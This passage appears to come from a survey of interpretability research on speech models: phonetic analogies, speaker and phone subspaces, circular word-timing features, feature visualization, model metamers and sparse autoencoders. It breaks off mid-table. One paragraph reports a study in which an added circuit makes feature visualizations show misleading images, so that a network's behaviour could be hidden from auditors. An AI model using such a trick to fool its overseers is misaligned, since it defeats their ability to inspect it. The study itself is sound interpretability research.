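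Some of these claims can be true when others are false. Suppose a layer has two numbers per activation and puts [t] at (0, 0), [d] at (1, 0), [p] at (0, 1) and [b] at (1, 4). A probe can detect voicing perfectly by checking whether the first number is above 0.5. But [d] − [t] + [p] is (1, 1), far from [b] at (1, 4). Even if [b] were at (1, 1), the network might treat everything short of the halfway point as voiceless and everything past it as voiced, in which case distance along the voicing direction would not measure the degree of voicing.

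### From word analogies to sound analogies

The classic evidence for addition comes from word2vec, an early method for making word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". This evidence is weaker than it looks because researchers usually exclude the three input words from the possible answers. Without that rule, the nearest word is often "king" itself. The vectors for "man" and "woman" are so similar that subtracting one and adding the other barely changes the vector for "king", and "queen" was already close to "king". Later researchers therefore recommended checking whether "king" minus "queen" points the same way as "man" minus "woman".

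In *[b] = [d]*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) build sound analogies by using the PanPhon database to find quadruplets of phones in which the first two differ in exactly the same features as the last two. For example, [b], [p], [d] and [t] give one analogy about voicing and another about place of articulation. TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences from 630 speakers, has 236 such quadruplets. VoxAngeles, the collection from 95 other languages, has 468, and 68% of those contain at least one phone that TIMIT's English lacks.

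For each quadruplet, they draw 1,000 random examples of each phone and compute the average cosine similarity between [b] and [d] − [t] + [p]. The analogy succeeds if

$$\overline{\cos}(\text{[b]}, \text{other phones}) < \overline{\cos}(\text{[b]}, \text{[d]} - \text{[t]} + \text{[p]}) < \overline{\cos}(\text{[b]}, \text{other [b]s}).$$

The lower baseline compares [b] with random phones that aren't [b], and the upper one compares [b] with [b] from other recordings. Ten repetitions give a 99% confidence interval for each average, and the intervals must not overlap. These are the success rates, using the best layer of each model:

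| Representation | English (TIMIT) | 95 other languages (VoxAngeles) |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCC | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

MFCCs are a compact summary of the shape of the spectrum, computed without any learning. WavLM learned from English alone but does just as well on the other languages. HuBERT drops by half, and the reason is unclear because the two models differ in both their training data and their task.

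The networks probably add less than the table suggests, though. The MFCC scores come from processing a whole utterance and then averaging the frames of each phone. When Choi and colleagues cut each phone out of the audio first, MFCCs reached 67% on TIMIT and 50% on VoxAngeles, higher than HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 scored on the other languages. They suspect MFCCs do better this way because each phone's loudness is normalised separately.

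The lower baseline is also easy to beat. [d] and [p] each differ from [b] in only one way, so both should already resemble [b] more than a random phone does. If voicing moved [t] to [d] along one direction and [p] to [b] along an unrelated one, [d] − [t] + [p] would be [p] plus an irrelevant vector, and it could still beat the baseline. The "king" and "queen" example has the same problem. A tougher baseline would be the similarity between [b] and unmodified [p] or [d].

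Choi and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem. It checks whether differences that should match, such as [d] − [t] and [b] − [p], are more alike than mismatched ones. The speech models again beat the spectral features, which is better evidence for addition than the 94% figure. But only 36 of the 236 TIMIT quadruplets were usable, and the best layers were in the middle of the networks rather than at the end.

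### How widely does one direction apply?

If addition held exactly, [d] − [t] alone would give the voicing vector. Choi and colleagues compared vectors made from a single pair of phones with vectors averaged over all phones that have or lack a feature, and found a cosine similarity of only around 0.5. Noise is unlikely to explain this, since most phones in TIMIT have hundreds of examples. Choi and colleagues point out that the phones in a pair often differ in several features, which would mix other contrasts into the vector. The voicing direction could also vary from one pair to the next. Repeating the comparison using only pairs that differ in voicing alone would help decide between these explanations.

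In vision models, directions often fail to carry over from one kind of image to another. Sonthalia and colleagues studied 46 image networks and tested, for example, whether changing two to three has the same direction for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. Within one kind of image, they almost always found a consistent direction. Across different kinds, the directions for "two to three" aligned better than chance in only 47% of cases, and some of those cases had cosines as low as 0.03. The figure was 18% for "dry to wet" and 82% for "ancient to modern". Networks trained to match images with captions shared directions across kinds of image much more than ordinary classifiers did, perhaps because a caption can contain the word "three" whichever kind of image it describes.

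The sounds [b] and [d] are far more alike than a handwritten 3 and an image of three fingers, so the speech models have an easier task, and the comparison doesn't show that they are better at abstraction. A fairer comparison would test whether a voicing vector from clear studio speech still works on whispered or very noisy speech.

A model can represent voicing as a linear direction without being trained on audio. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) examined the output of one attention head in Llama 3.2, a text model, for 5,742 words. Voiced consonants and their voiceless counterparts formed a consistent linear pattern along one of the main axes of variation. Whatever the model learned about voicing must have come from written language.

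### Does more of the vector mean more voicing?

To test the claim about degree, Choi and colleagues trained a vocoder, a network that turns activations back into sound, on WavLM's final layer. They computed a voicing vector by subtracting the average activation for voiceless consonants from the average for voiced ones. They picked a phone in a recording, added $\lambda$ times the vector to each of its frames, and resynthesised the audio. They did this for 3,000 recordings per feature, with $\lambda$ ranging from −5 to 5.

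All eight tested features gradually shifted the matching acoustic measurement in the direction that phonetics predicts. Adding more of the voicing vector makes the vocal folds start vibrating earlier in a [b], eventually while the lips are still closed, and adding less makes them start later. The rounding vector lowered the resonances of [i], as happens in the vowel of French "tu", which English doesn't have. The changes are steady but not proportional to $\lambda$, and some level off, since a fully sonorant sound can't become much more sonorant.

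Two controls make this more convincing. With $\lambda = 0$, resynthesis left the measurements almost unchanged, so the vocoder isn't causing the shifts by itself. Vectors made from MFCCs, with a vocoder trained for MFCCs, had almost no systematic effect, so MFCCs don't give usable directions despite their decent score on the analogy test.

However, the experiment can't show that WavLM uses the voicing direction, because the edit comes after WavLM's last layer and only the vocoder processes it. Testing this would require adding the vector in a middle layer and checking whether WavLM's predictions for nearby masked frames change as they should for a more voiced sound. The vocoder might also be smoothing over gaps, since it was trained on natural speech, where partial voicing is common. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the behaviour could be specific to the one vocoder design they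 used.

### Speakers and sounds

Any speaker can produce a [b], so who is speaking and what they are saying vary independently. In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) reasoned that a good speech model should therefore keep the two in perpendicular sets of directions. They studied CPC and APC, two older kinds of model that learn by predicting upcoming frames. They averaged all the frames for each of 40 speakers, and did the same for each of 39 phones. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to the speaker averages to get speaker directions and to the phone averages to get phone directions.

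In the larger CPC model, each of the top 20 speaker directions had an average similarity of just 0.13 with the closest phone direction, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 parallel. Random directions in a space of 512 dimensions would score about 0.11, so the low similarity alone doesn't show that training separates speaker and phone information. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, found that the main speaker and phone directions were strongly aligned in an untrained CPC model but largely separate in all six trained models they tested, including HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. An untrained HuBERT also showed fairly high separation in its last layers, so the architecture may account for part of the effect.

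Liu and colleagues also deleted the speaker directions. For each direction $v$ of length 1, they replaced an activation $z$ with

$$z' = z - (z^\top v)\,v.$$

In the larger CPC model, removing the speaker directions raised a speaker probe's error rate from 0.45% to 82%, while a phone probe's error rate stayed at about 25%. When the directions came from a different set of speakers, the speaker probe's error rate rose to only 66%. Guessing among 40 speakers would give an error rate of 97.5%, so a good deal of speaker information remained.

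In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) tested whether a set of directions contains everything a model represents about a property and excludes information about other properties. HuBERT's phone directions do well on both tests. Speaker directions found from 40 people did not transfer well to 40 new people, and using 1,172 people helped only a little. Adding dimensions improved transfer, but the speaker directions then also contained phone information. The difference between phones and speakers may arise because a few dozen phones can share a small set of dimensions, while the set of possible voices is open-ended.

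The results also depended on the method used to find the directions. Directions taken from the weights of a trained probe contained nearly all the phone information in HuBERT, yet much of it could also be recovered from the rest of the representation. Naowarat and colleagues found the same redundancy for gender in BERT. In both text and speech, a probe's direction is thus one of several that carry the information, so it is risky to call it the direction the network uses.

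*LinearVC* (Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding one fixed vector to WavLM's sixth-layer activations could turn one person's voice into another's, as it would if speakers differed by simple addition. The voice changed and the words stayed intelligible, but the result didn't sound much like the target speaker. The researchers measured similarity by the error rate of a speaker verification system, which would be 50% if the system couldn't tell converted speech from the real person. The error rate was 7.7% for adding a vector, 27.7% for rotating the activations, and 31.8% for an unrestricted linear map.

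A linear map relates one voice to another fairly well, but a single direction doesn't. Rotation moves each phone's activation differently, so the step from one speaker to another depends on which phone is being spoken. *SSL-GMMVC* (2026) fits separate linear maps to different regions of the space, on the grounds that a single map can't adapt to differences between groups of sounds.

Tone languages can be used to test the idea that independence leads to separation. In Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai, pitch distinguishes words, but some syllables allow only certain tones, so tones and phones aren't fully independent. Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, measured this dependence and found it weakest in Mandarin and strongest in Thai. The tone and phone directions in wav2vec 2.0 models were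 closest to perpendicular for Mandarin and furthest from it for Thai, as the idea predicts. Three languages would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, so this result is only suggestive.

### Several phones in one frame

The main analogy test averages all the frames of a phone, which could make the geometry look more regular than it is. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* repeats the test using only the central frame of each phone. The success rates were similar and often higher, so averaging over time doesn't create that regularity.

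The same frame also supports analogies about the phones before and after it. The study finds that the models use different, nearly perpendicular voicing vectors for the previous, current and next phone. If there were only one voicing vector, a frame in the middle of the [t] in "bad tip" would contain it because of the preceding [d], and the frame wouldn't show which of the two consonants was voiced. The vectors get shorter with distance from the current phone, so the current phone has the largest influence.

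In WavLM, these positions are defined by phones rather than by fixed intervals of time such as "100 milliseconds ago". The switch from "next phone" to "current phone" happens at the boundaries that phoneticians marked by hand, so the model represents where phones begin and end, although nobody gave it any boundaries. Because each position has its own vector, "the voicing direction" is shorthand for a small family of directions, and someone who searches for just one will miss the rest.

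### Features that form circles

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) challenged the view that all features of language models are one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into parts that are independent or never occur together. In several text models, the days of the week form a circle in calendar order. They found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use this circle for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday. The circle lies in a plane, so linear probes can find it, but it needs two directions, and the strict linear representation hypothesis allows only one per feature.

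*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested three text models and found that the days of the week, though arranged in a circle, behave like seven separate states. Distance along the circle therefore doesn't measure how far the time is from one day to the next, as it would if Monday evening lay a little closer to Tuesday. When an early activation in Llama-3.1-8B was moved around the circle, the output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly in between. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and pushing the activation along the circle hardly affected the hour the model predicted.

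Speech models also contain a circular representation, which tracks how much of a word has passed. In *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) grouped words by duration, averaged the models' representations of them frame by frame, and projected the averages onto a plane. In all ten trained models they tested, including Whisper's encoder, the projected averages made almost exactly one full turn from the start of a word to its end. In HuBERT, the angle rose nearly in proportion to the share of the word that had passed ($R^2 = 0.983$).

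An untrained HuBERT showed a weaker version of the same circle, so the averages alone don't prove that the model learned anything about words. Most English words in running speech have one syllable, so the circle might just follow the rise and fall of loudness. To test this, Naowarat and colleagues marked a word boundary in continuous speech each time the path completed a loop. The F-score, which reflects both missed and false boundaries, was 64.3% with the trained HuBERT, against 43.9% for the best published method based on jumps between neighbouring frames. The method didn't work well with the untrained model. The comparison with the older method isn't entirely fair, because Naowarat and colleagues needed labelled word boundaries to find the plane and the older method doesn't, but the result shows that the trained model's circle exists in individual words as well as in averages.

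This circle is a better candidate for a continuous feature than the weekdays are. A recording passes through every stage of a word in steps of 20 milliseconds, so natural speech should fill the whole circle, whereas Gupta and colleagues found the gaps between weekdays empty even in ordinary text. The circle still needs a causal test like the one Engels and colleagues ran on weekdays. One could rotate Whisper's activations in this plane halfway through "banana", so that they resemble the end of a word, and see whether the decoder starts a new word there.

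## Does feature visualization work on sound?

A probe can only find a property that somebody thought to label. Feature visualization instead starts from a neuron or a direction, and a person then works out what its most activating inputs have in common. Neuroscientists were already using this approach in the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel recorded from a cell in a cat's visual cortex while showing the cat images, and found that the cell fired strongly for bars of light in certain positions and orientations.

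The simplest form of feature visualization uses top-activating examples. A researcher runs a large collection of inputs through the network and keeps the few that activate a neuron most, often the top nine. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) lists several weaknesses of this approach. The collection may not contain the most informative inputs, and the top nine may reflect only one of several things the neuron responds to. It can also be unclear which part of an input matters. If a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a neuron, the cause could be the bird or the branch. In speech, if a neuron's top clips all contain the word "bad", the neuron might be responding to the [b], the vowel or the whole word.

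The other form, activation maximization, creates an input from scratch. It starts with random noise $x_0$ and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the neuron's activation $a$ fastest:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

If $x$ is the spectrogram of "bad tip", the derivative measures how slightly raising each of the spectrogram's roughly 4,800 numbers would affect the neuron. The step size $\epsilon$ controls how far all the numbers move in one step. Training a network uses the same kind of derivative to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. In principle, this shows whether the neuron responds to the bird or the branch, because the procedure adds a branch only if a branch raises the activation.

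### Why images needed a prior

The update rule alone rarely produces a recognisable picture. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly activates a classifier's "bell pepper" neuron but looks like noise to a person. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that following the derivative often adds very fine detail, while natural images consist mostly of coarser structure. The network has only learned to handle photographs, and the optimisation soon produces images unlike them.

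Researchers therefore added a prior, a constraint that keeps the search near natural images. One option is to subtract a penalty $R(x)$ for unnatural inputs:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2\,\frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle. Other methods blur the image at every step, or shift, rotate and rescale it at random so that only robust patterns remain. Zhu and Cangelosi adjust the image's frequency components instead of its pixels.

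A stronger prior is a generator, a second network that turns a short code $h$ into a realistic image $G(h)$. The search then looks for the code whose image activates the neuron most:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(G(h_t))}{\partial h_t}.$$

Nguyen and colleagues found that this greatly improved the images. It also makes it harder to tell from the images what a neuron responds to, because a generator that has learned to draw whole peppers may draw one even if the neuron responds only to shiny green skin.

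### What later tests in vision found

Vision researchers refined feature visualizations for years before anyone measured whether these synthetic images help people understand a network. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, showed people nine images for one unit of an image classifier (here, a set of neurons that apply the same filter across the image). They then showed two copies of a photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. Someone who understands that the unit responds to dogs' eyes, for example, should choose the copy where the eyes are visible. People were right 60% of the time with no images to guide them, 68% with synthetic images, and 66 to 67% with real photographs and other alternatives. Synthetic images therefore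 had no clear advantage, even though the task was meant to show their strength, which is separating what causes a unit to activate from what merely occurs alongside the cause.

Two years later, a larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image models. People predicted which of two new photographs would activate a unit more strongly. They were right about 80% of the time when guided by real photographs, and synthetic images helped less in every model where the two could be compared.

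Even the 80% depends on an easy test, in which one photograph was among the most activating in the dataset and the other among the least. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues instead used photographs that produced slightly less extreme activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with real photographs and fell almost to chance with synthetic images. People had learned only what the unit does at its peak.

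*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested whether feature visualizations can mislead by adding a small circuit to an image classifier. The circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or a visualization in progress, so a unit that responds to feathers in photographs can produce a picture of a donut when visualized. Rearranging the visualizations of an entire layer this way lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Someone could therefore use this method to hide a network's behaviour from an auditor.

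Ordinary networks don't contain such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified one. They used final-layer units, whose classes are known, and compared how earlier layers respond to each unit's visualization and to real photographs of its class. Throughout the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a visualization of the "cat" unit were about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity rose only in the last third, so the visualization activates the "cat" unit through largely different processing than real photographs do.

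They also proved that knowing a function's highest and lowest points isn't enough to predict its other values, even roughly, without strong assumptions about the function. For example, one neuron might respond at full strength to [b] and at 60% to every other voiced sound, while another responds only to [b], yet the same input could activate both most strongly. The proof doesn't require the input to be an image, so it also applies to speech models.

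### Synthesising speech

Two groups tried activation maximization on speech in 2019. Beckmann, Kegler and colleagues (*SpeechVGG*, 2019) trained VGG-16, a network design from image recognition, to recognise spoken words from spectrograms. They used "deep dream", a version of the method that maximises the average activation of a whole layer instead of one neuron. The first block of layers gave fine, edge-like patterns, and the next gave regular horizontal bars, which might reflect the harmonics of a voice. The last two blocks gave larger patterns that Beckmann and colleagues "speculate" could be phonemes or formants.

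These pictures are weak evidence. Later layers combine information from larger areas of the spectrogram, so they could show larger patterns even if the network had learned nothing about phonemes. The study doesn't compare the pictures with ones from an untrained VGG-16 or measure whether the supposed formants lie at the right frequencies.

In *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances*, Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to classify 35 short spoken commands, such as "left" and "off". They then generated spectrograms that maximised the network's output for each command, and converted them into audio with a vocoder. They did this once with the classifier alone and once with a decoder trained on recordings of the same commands. The decoder plays the same role as the generator for images.

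With the classifier alone, the method reached the intended class 96.8% of the time, but the spectrograms contained seemingly random dots. Soomro and colleagues then tested these spectrograms on a second classifier they had trained to the same specifications. It recognised the intended word only 7.6% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. Most of what had raised the activation was therefore specific to the first network, even though the second had the same design and task. When the method also used the decoder, the second classifier recognised the intended word 67.5% of the time, and the spectrograms showed horizontal bands resembling formants.

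Listeners still heard little clear speech. They rated each sound from 1 ("completely unclear speech") to 5. With the decoder, 23 of the 35 commands averaged above 1.5, compared with one command without it. That is a low threshold, since a score of 2 was described as poor. Listeners also saw the intended word before rating, which makes it easier to hear in distorted audio. The vocoder also limited the quality, as even real recordings scored only around 4 after passing through it.

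The decoder also makes the improvement hard to interpret. It was trained on only 35 words, so almost anything it produces will resemble one of them. The experiment also targeted output neurons, whose meaning was already known. It showed that the method can produce a vaguely recognisable "left" from the neuron for "left", but an interpretability method is most useful for neurons whose meaning is unknown.

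Krug and Stober (2020), in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, studied hidden neurons in an 11-layer network that predicts letters from spectrograms. For each phoneme, they aligned many recordings at the moment that mattered most for the prediction, averaged the activations, and removed those that had little influence on the output. The resulting profiles, called GradNAPs, show which neurons respond most to each phoneme. They then synthesised one input for the five most responsive neurons together.

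In the second layer, this worked for the vowel in "bad" (/AE/). The synthetic spectrogram had high energy around 700 and 1900 Hz, where this vowel has its first two formants. The spectrogram for /T/ had several quick changes from high to low energy across most frequencies, as happens when a speaker closes off the air. Phonetics provides an independent way to check these visualizations, which is available for few image neurons.

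However, the second layer is very close to the input, and Krug and Stober had already found the same two formants by averaging real spectrograms of the vowel. In deeper layers, the synthetic inputs were repetitive and unnatural, and Krug and Stober left them out of the paper because they were hard to interpret. They considered stronger regularisation but warned that it could make the results misleading.

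Vision researchers have kept developing synthesis methods. Zhu and Cangelosi apply synthesis to a transformer and to older image networks, and *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) tested a newer method with 191 people. But researchers studying audio neurons have mostly gone back to using real recordings.

### Listening to the top clips

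*Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* shows that simply listening to clips can reveal a lot about a model's neurons. It uses 10,000 two-second clips and Whisper-tiny, the smallest version of the model. For each neuron, the method finds the clips that activate it most strongly and amplifies the sound around the frame where activation peaks, so that a listener can tell which part of the clip matters.

The study lists the first 50 neurons in one layer of the encoder. Of these, 37 have labels that describe speech sounds, such as "m", "w" or "th". Three others are the noise and microphone neurons, and the remaining ten have no label. Some of the 37 speech labels cover a group of phones, such as "b/d", or a short sequence, such as "st" or "eer". Three neurons have the label "w".

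The labels describe what the strongest clips have in common, which isn't enough to conclude that 74% of the neurons are understood. Some of the same neurons responded to other sounds at lower activations. Zimmermann and colleagues similarly found that people stopped understanding a unit as soon as they looked at photographs with less extreme activations. The audio study also doesn't test whether another listener would choose the same labels, or whether the labels predict a neuron's response to new clips.

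The same clips gave very different results in Whisper's decoder. One neuron in the decoder's first layer was most active for "cheese", "for lunch" and "dinner", another for numbers, and another for verbs such as "throw" and "shaking". These resemble neurons in a text model. The method can therefore find both speech sounds and word meanings in one network, depending on where it is applied. In *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, Sadov also looked for features in Whisper-tiny and larger versions of the model.

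Other studies use counts instead of a listener. *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024) uses recordings in which every frame already has a phone label. For each frame, it marks the 1% of neurons with the largest activations, then computes how often each neuron is in this group when a given phone is present. This method uses every frame, including those where a neuron's activation is below its peak.

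For a general audio model, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) measures how selective each neuron is. It computes the share of clips in each sound class that activate the neuron, scales these shares so that they add up to 1, and takes their entropy:

$$-\sum_c \tilde{P}^{(c)} \log \tilde{P}^{(c)}.$$

The entropy is 0 if only one class activates the neuron and highest if all classes activate it equally often. The measure comes from research on text models, where it identified neurons specific to one language. It applies easily to sound because it requires only activations and labels, but it can find only the labeled classes.

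Comparing strong responses with weak ones also helps. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) contrasts clips that reach at least 60% of a neuron's maximum activation with clips that stay below 20%. If speech is present in both groups, it can't explain the difference in activation. *Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear* (2026) compares each real recording with random noise of the same length and roughly the same average and variance, and looks for neurons that respond more to the recording. The spectrum of the noise can still differ from that of the recording, so such a neuron might respond to speech or just to any sound with more energy at low frequencies.

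### Describing audio neurons in words

*Audio Network Dissection* (AND; Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) automates the listening. An audio captioning model first describes every clip in a collection. A language model then summarises what the captions have in common for the clips that activate a neuron most, and does the same for the clips that activate it least. The method deletes any point that appears in both summaries, so "clear sound" doesn't end up in the neuron's description if every clip in the collection is clear.

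Wu and colleagues tested this on general sound models rather than speech models, using 50 kinds of sound, such as dog barks and pouring water. Each neuron in the final layer stands for one kind, so its correct name is known. A version of the method that picks from a list of the 50 names named every neuron correctly in AST, a model trained with labels. It named 58% correctly in BEATs, a self-supervised model to which they had added only a final layer trained with labels. Part of this difference is due to BEATs misclassifying more sounds than AST.

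Hidden neurons have no known correct description, so Wu and colleagues wanted people to judge the descriptions. They first tried crowd workers, as vision studies do, but the workers' answers weren't good enough, probably because it is hard to put into words what a group of sounds has in common. Most people can say what nine photographs share, so this failure suggests a difference between sound and images. The researchers then rated the descriptions of 120 neurons themselves, and the best version averaged 3.49 out of 5. These ratings are probably generous, since the raters had developed the method.

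They also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that matter for a particular sound. In AST, removing about 2,800 neurons per sound, chosen by their descriptions, lowered the model's confidence in the target sound by 10.7 on average and in other sounds by 6.8. Removing 3,000 random neurons lowered both by about 13.5. The descriptions therefore carry some information about what the neurons do, but removing the chosen neurons also affected unrelated sounds considerably. In BEATs, a self-supervised model, the effect on the target sound was almost the same as on other sounds.

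The training objective, more than the modality, seems to determine whether late neurons have a clear theme. Wu and colleagues call a neuron uninterpretable if the captions of its top clips have too little in common. The share of such neurons falls from the early to the late layers of AST, which was trained with labels, but stays about the same throughout the self-supervised BEATs. When they trained all of BEATs further with labels, its later layers became more like those of AST. MILAN, an earlier vision study, found a similar pattern in an image classifier trained with labels.

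But the test favours networks trained with labels. They learned to separate the same 50 kinds of sound in the test collection, and captions mostly name a sound's source. A neuron that responds to rising pitch in sirens, birds and voices would count as uninterpretable, although its behaviour is simple. The result may therefore show only that training with labels makes neurons fit those labels.

Wu and colleagues also report a difference from vision. In MILAN, image neurons whose descriptions contained more adjectives had more effect on the network's performance, but Wu and colleagues didn't find this in AST. The two studies used different networks and different systems to write the descriptions, so the difference is poor evidence that sound itself is the cause.

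### Model metamers

The closest thing to a fair comparison between sound and images comes from a neuroscience paper, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), which used the same synthesis procedure on both and had people judge the results. The procedure creates model metamers, synthetic inputs that produce nearly the same activations as a natural input at one stage of a network.

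To make a metamer of "bad tip", one would play the recording to the network and save its activations $A$ at, say, the seventh stage. The next step is to start from white noise, compute its activations $A'$ at the same stage and repeatedly adjust the noise to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}.$$

Feather and colleagues ran 24,000 such steps for each metamer. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of random pairs of recordings matched each other, and if the network gave the metamer and the original the same label. Stages after the seventh also match, because the network computes them from the seventh, but earlier stages can differ. Any difference between the recording and the metamer is therefore something the network has discarded by the seventh stage.

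This procedure tries to match activations that real speech produced, whereas activation maximization pushes a neuron's activation as high as possible. So if the result still sounds like noise, extreme activations can't be the reason. Feather and colleagues used no prior, because a prior makes synthetic inputs look more natural and so hides how far the network's representation differs from human perception.

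The study tested ten image networks trained to recognise objects and two audio networks trained to recognise words. One of the audio networks uses ResNet50, a design also common in vision, so the architectures partly overlap across the two modalities. Both audio networks begin with a fixed model of the inner ear that turns sound into something like a spectrogram. About 20 people took part in each experiment. For images, they chose from 16 categories, such as "bear" or "chair". For sounds, they typed the word in the middle of a two-second clip, with 793 possible answers.

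In both modalities, people recognised metamers from the early stages well but those from the late stages badly. Recognition of images fell nearly to chance at the latest stages, and late metamers of speech sounded like noise. The networks still recognised the metamers as accurately as the originals. People's scores for images and sounds can't be compared directly, because chance is 1 in 16 for images and 1 in 793 for words. But people's recognition declined with depth for every network tested, which makes the decline one of the better candidates for a finding that holds across modalities.

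Feather and colleagues then looked for the cause, though they ran several of their tests only on images. Four self-supervised image networks had the same problem, so it doesn't require training with labels. Making image networks rely less on texture and more on shape didn't help. They didn't test a self-supervised speech model like HuBERT. Doing so would be useful because HuBERT learns to predict hidden sounds, while the self-supervised image networks mostly learned to give different versions of the same picture similar activations.

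Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise in both modalities. In this method, the network trains on correctly labelled inputs that have been altered to make it give a wrong answer, with changes so small that a person would barely notice them. The improvement was consistent for image networks. For audio networks, altering the waveform helped in four of five cases, and altering the output of the inner-ear model helped more. Random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. Metamers from late layers remained harder to recognise than natural inputs in every case.

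A change in architecture also had similar effects on images and sound. Many networks reduce the resolution of their activations between layers without first filtering out fast variation, which can then reappear as a false slow pattern (aliasing). Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) reduced aliasing in audio networks and found that people recognised the metamers better, except those from the deepest layers. In the 2023 study, the same kind of change to an image network improved metamers from the middle stages but had little effect on those from the final stages.

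The experiments also explain the odd result Soomro and colleagues got with their second classifier. Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on the other networks for the same modality. The other networks usually couldn't recognise late metamers from an ordinary image network, and the metamers they could recognise were largely the ones that people could recognise. The audio networks showed the same relationship. Each network seems to be insensitive to some differences that affect both people and other networks. Audio metamers transferred somewhat better between networks than image metamers did, perhaps because all the audio networks share the same model of the inner ear.

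This limits what one can learn from a single synthetic sound, because it may describe only one set of trained weights. A second network trained on the same data might respond to something quite different. Soomro and colleagues' check is worth repeating in any study that synthesises inputs.

### What makes sound harder

Synthesis without a prior fails for both images and sound, and in both, top-activating examples make a neuron look simpler than it is. Sound adds further difficulties, the first of which is choosing a prior. Feather and colleagues found that a smoothness penalty made an image network's metamers easier to recognise, though less so than adversarial training did. For audio, they write that it is "not obvious what to use for a regularizer".

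The usual regularisation methods for images fit speech badly. Penalising differences between neighbouring values removes speckle from a photograph, but in a waveform it would also remove [s] and the burst of a [t], because these sounds are noise. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after being rotated by a few degrees, whereas rotating a spectrogram mixes up time and frequency. Moving a spectrogram sideways only delays the sound, but moving it up raises the formants and can change the vowel. A decoder trained on a large and varied collection of speech would avoid these problems, but would make it harder to know what the neuron contributed.

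The results are also harder for people to interpret than images. People can compare nine pictures at a glance, but they have to play nine clips one after another and remember them. If the network takes spectrograms as input, a vocoder has to convert the synthetic spectrogram into audio first, which adds distortions.

Speech does make it easier to check what a neuron responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues' prediction test would be easy to adapt to Whisper. Listeners would hear the clips that most activate a neuron, then two new clips, and judge which of the two activates it more. With phone labels for every frame, a program could take the same test using only the neuron's label, such as "w". If the program did well and the listeners did badly, the neuron would be easy to understand, but its feature would be hard to hear. If both did badly on clips with moderate activations, the label would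 be wrong or incomplete.

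## Do sparse autoencoders find the same kind of features in speech?

The clips that most strongly activate a Whisper neuron often have something in common, but quite different sounds can also activate it weakly. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to avoid this problem by learning directions in the model's activation space. Researchers then look for features among these directions instead of among neurons.

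### Splitting a frame into features

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. Aparin and colleagues write them as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $x$ is the activation for one frame and $f(x)$ lists how active each feature is. The function $\sigma$ sets most of that list to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the directions that remain active. Training adjusts the weights to make this reconstruction close to the original:

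$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2.$$

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, the dictionary has four directions, and a frame from the [b] in "bad" gives $x = (2.1,\ 0.9,\ 1.0)$. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the encoder scores each feature by taking the dot product of $x$ and the feature's direction.

| Feature | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
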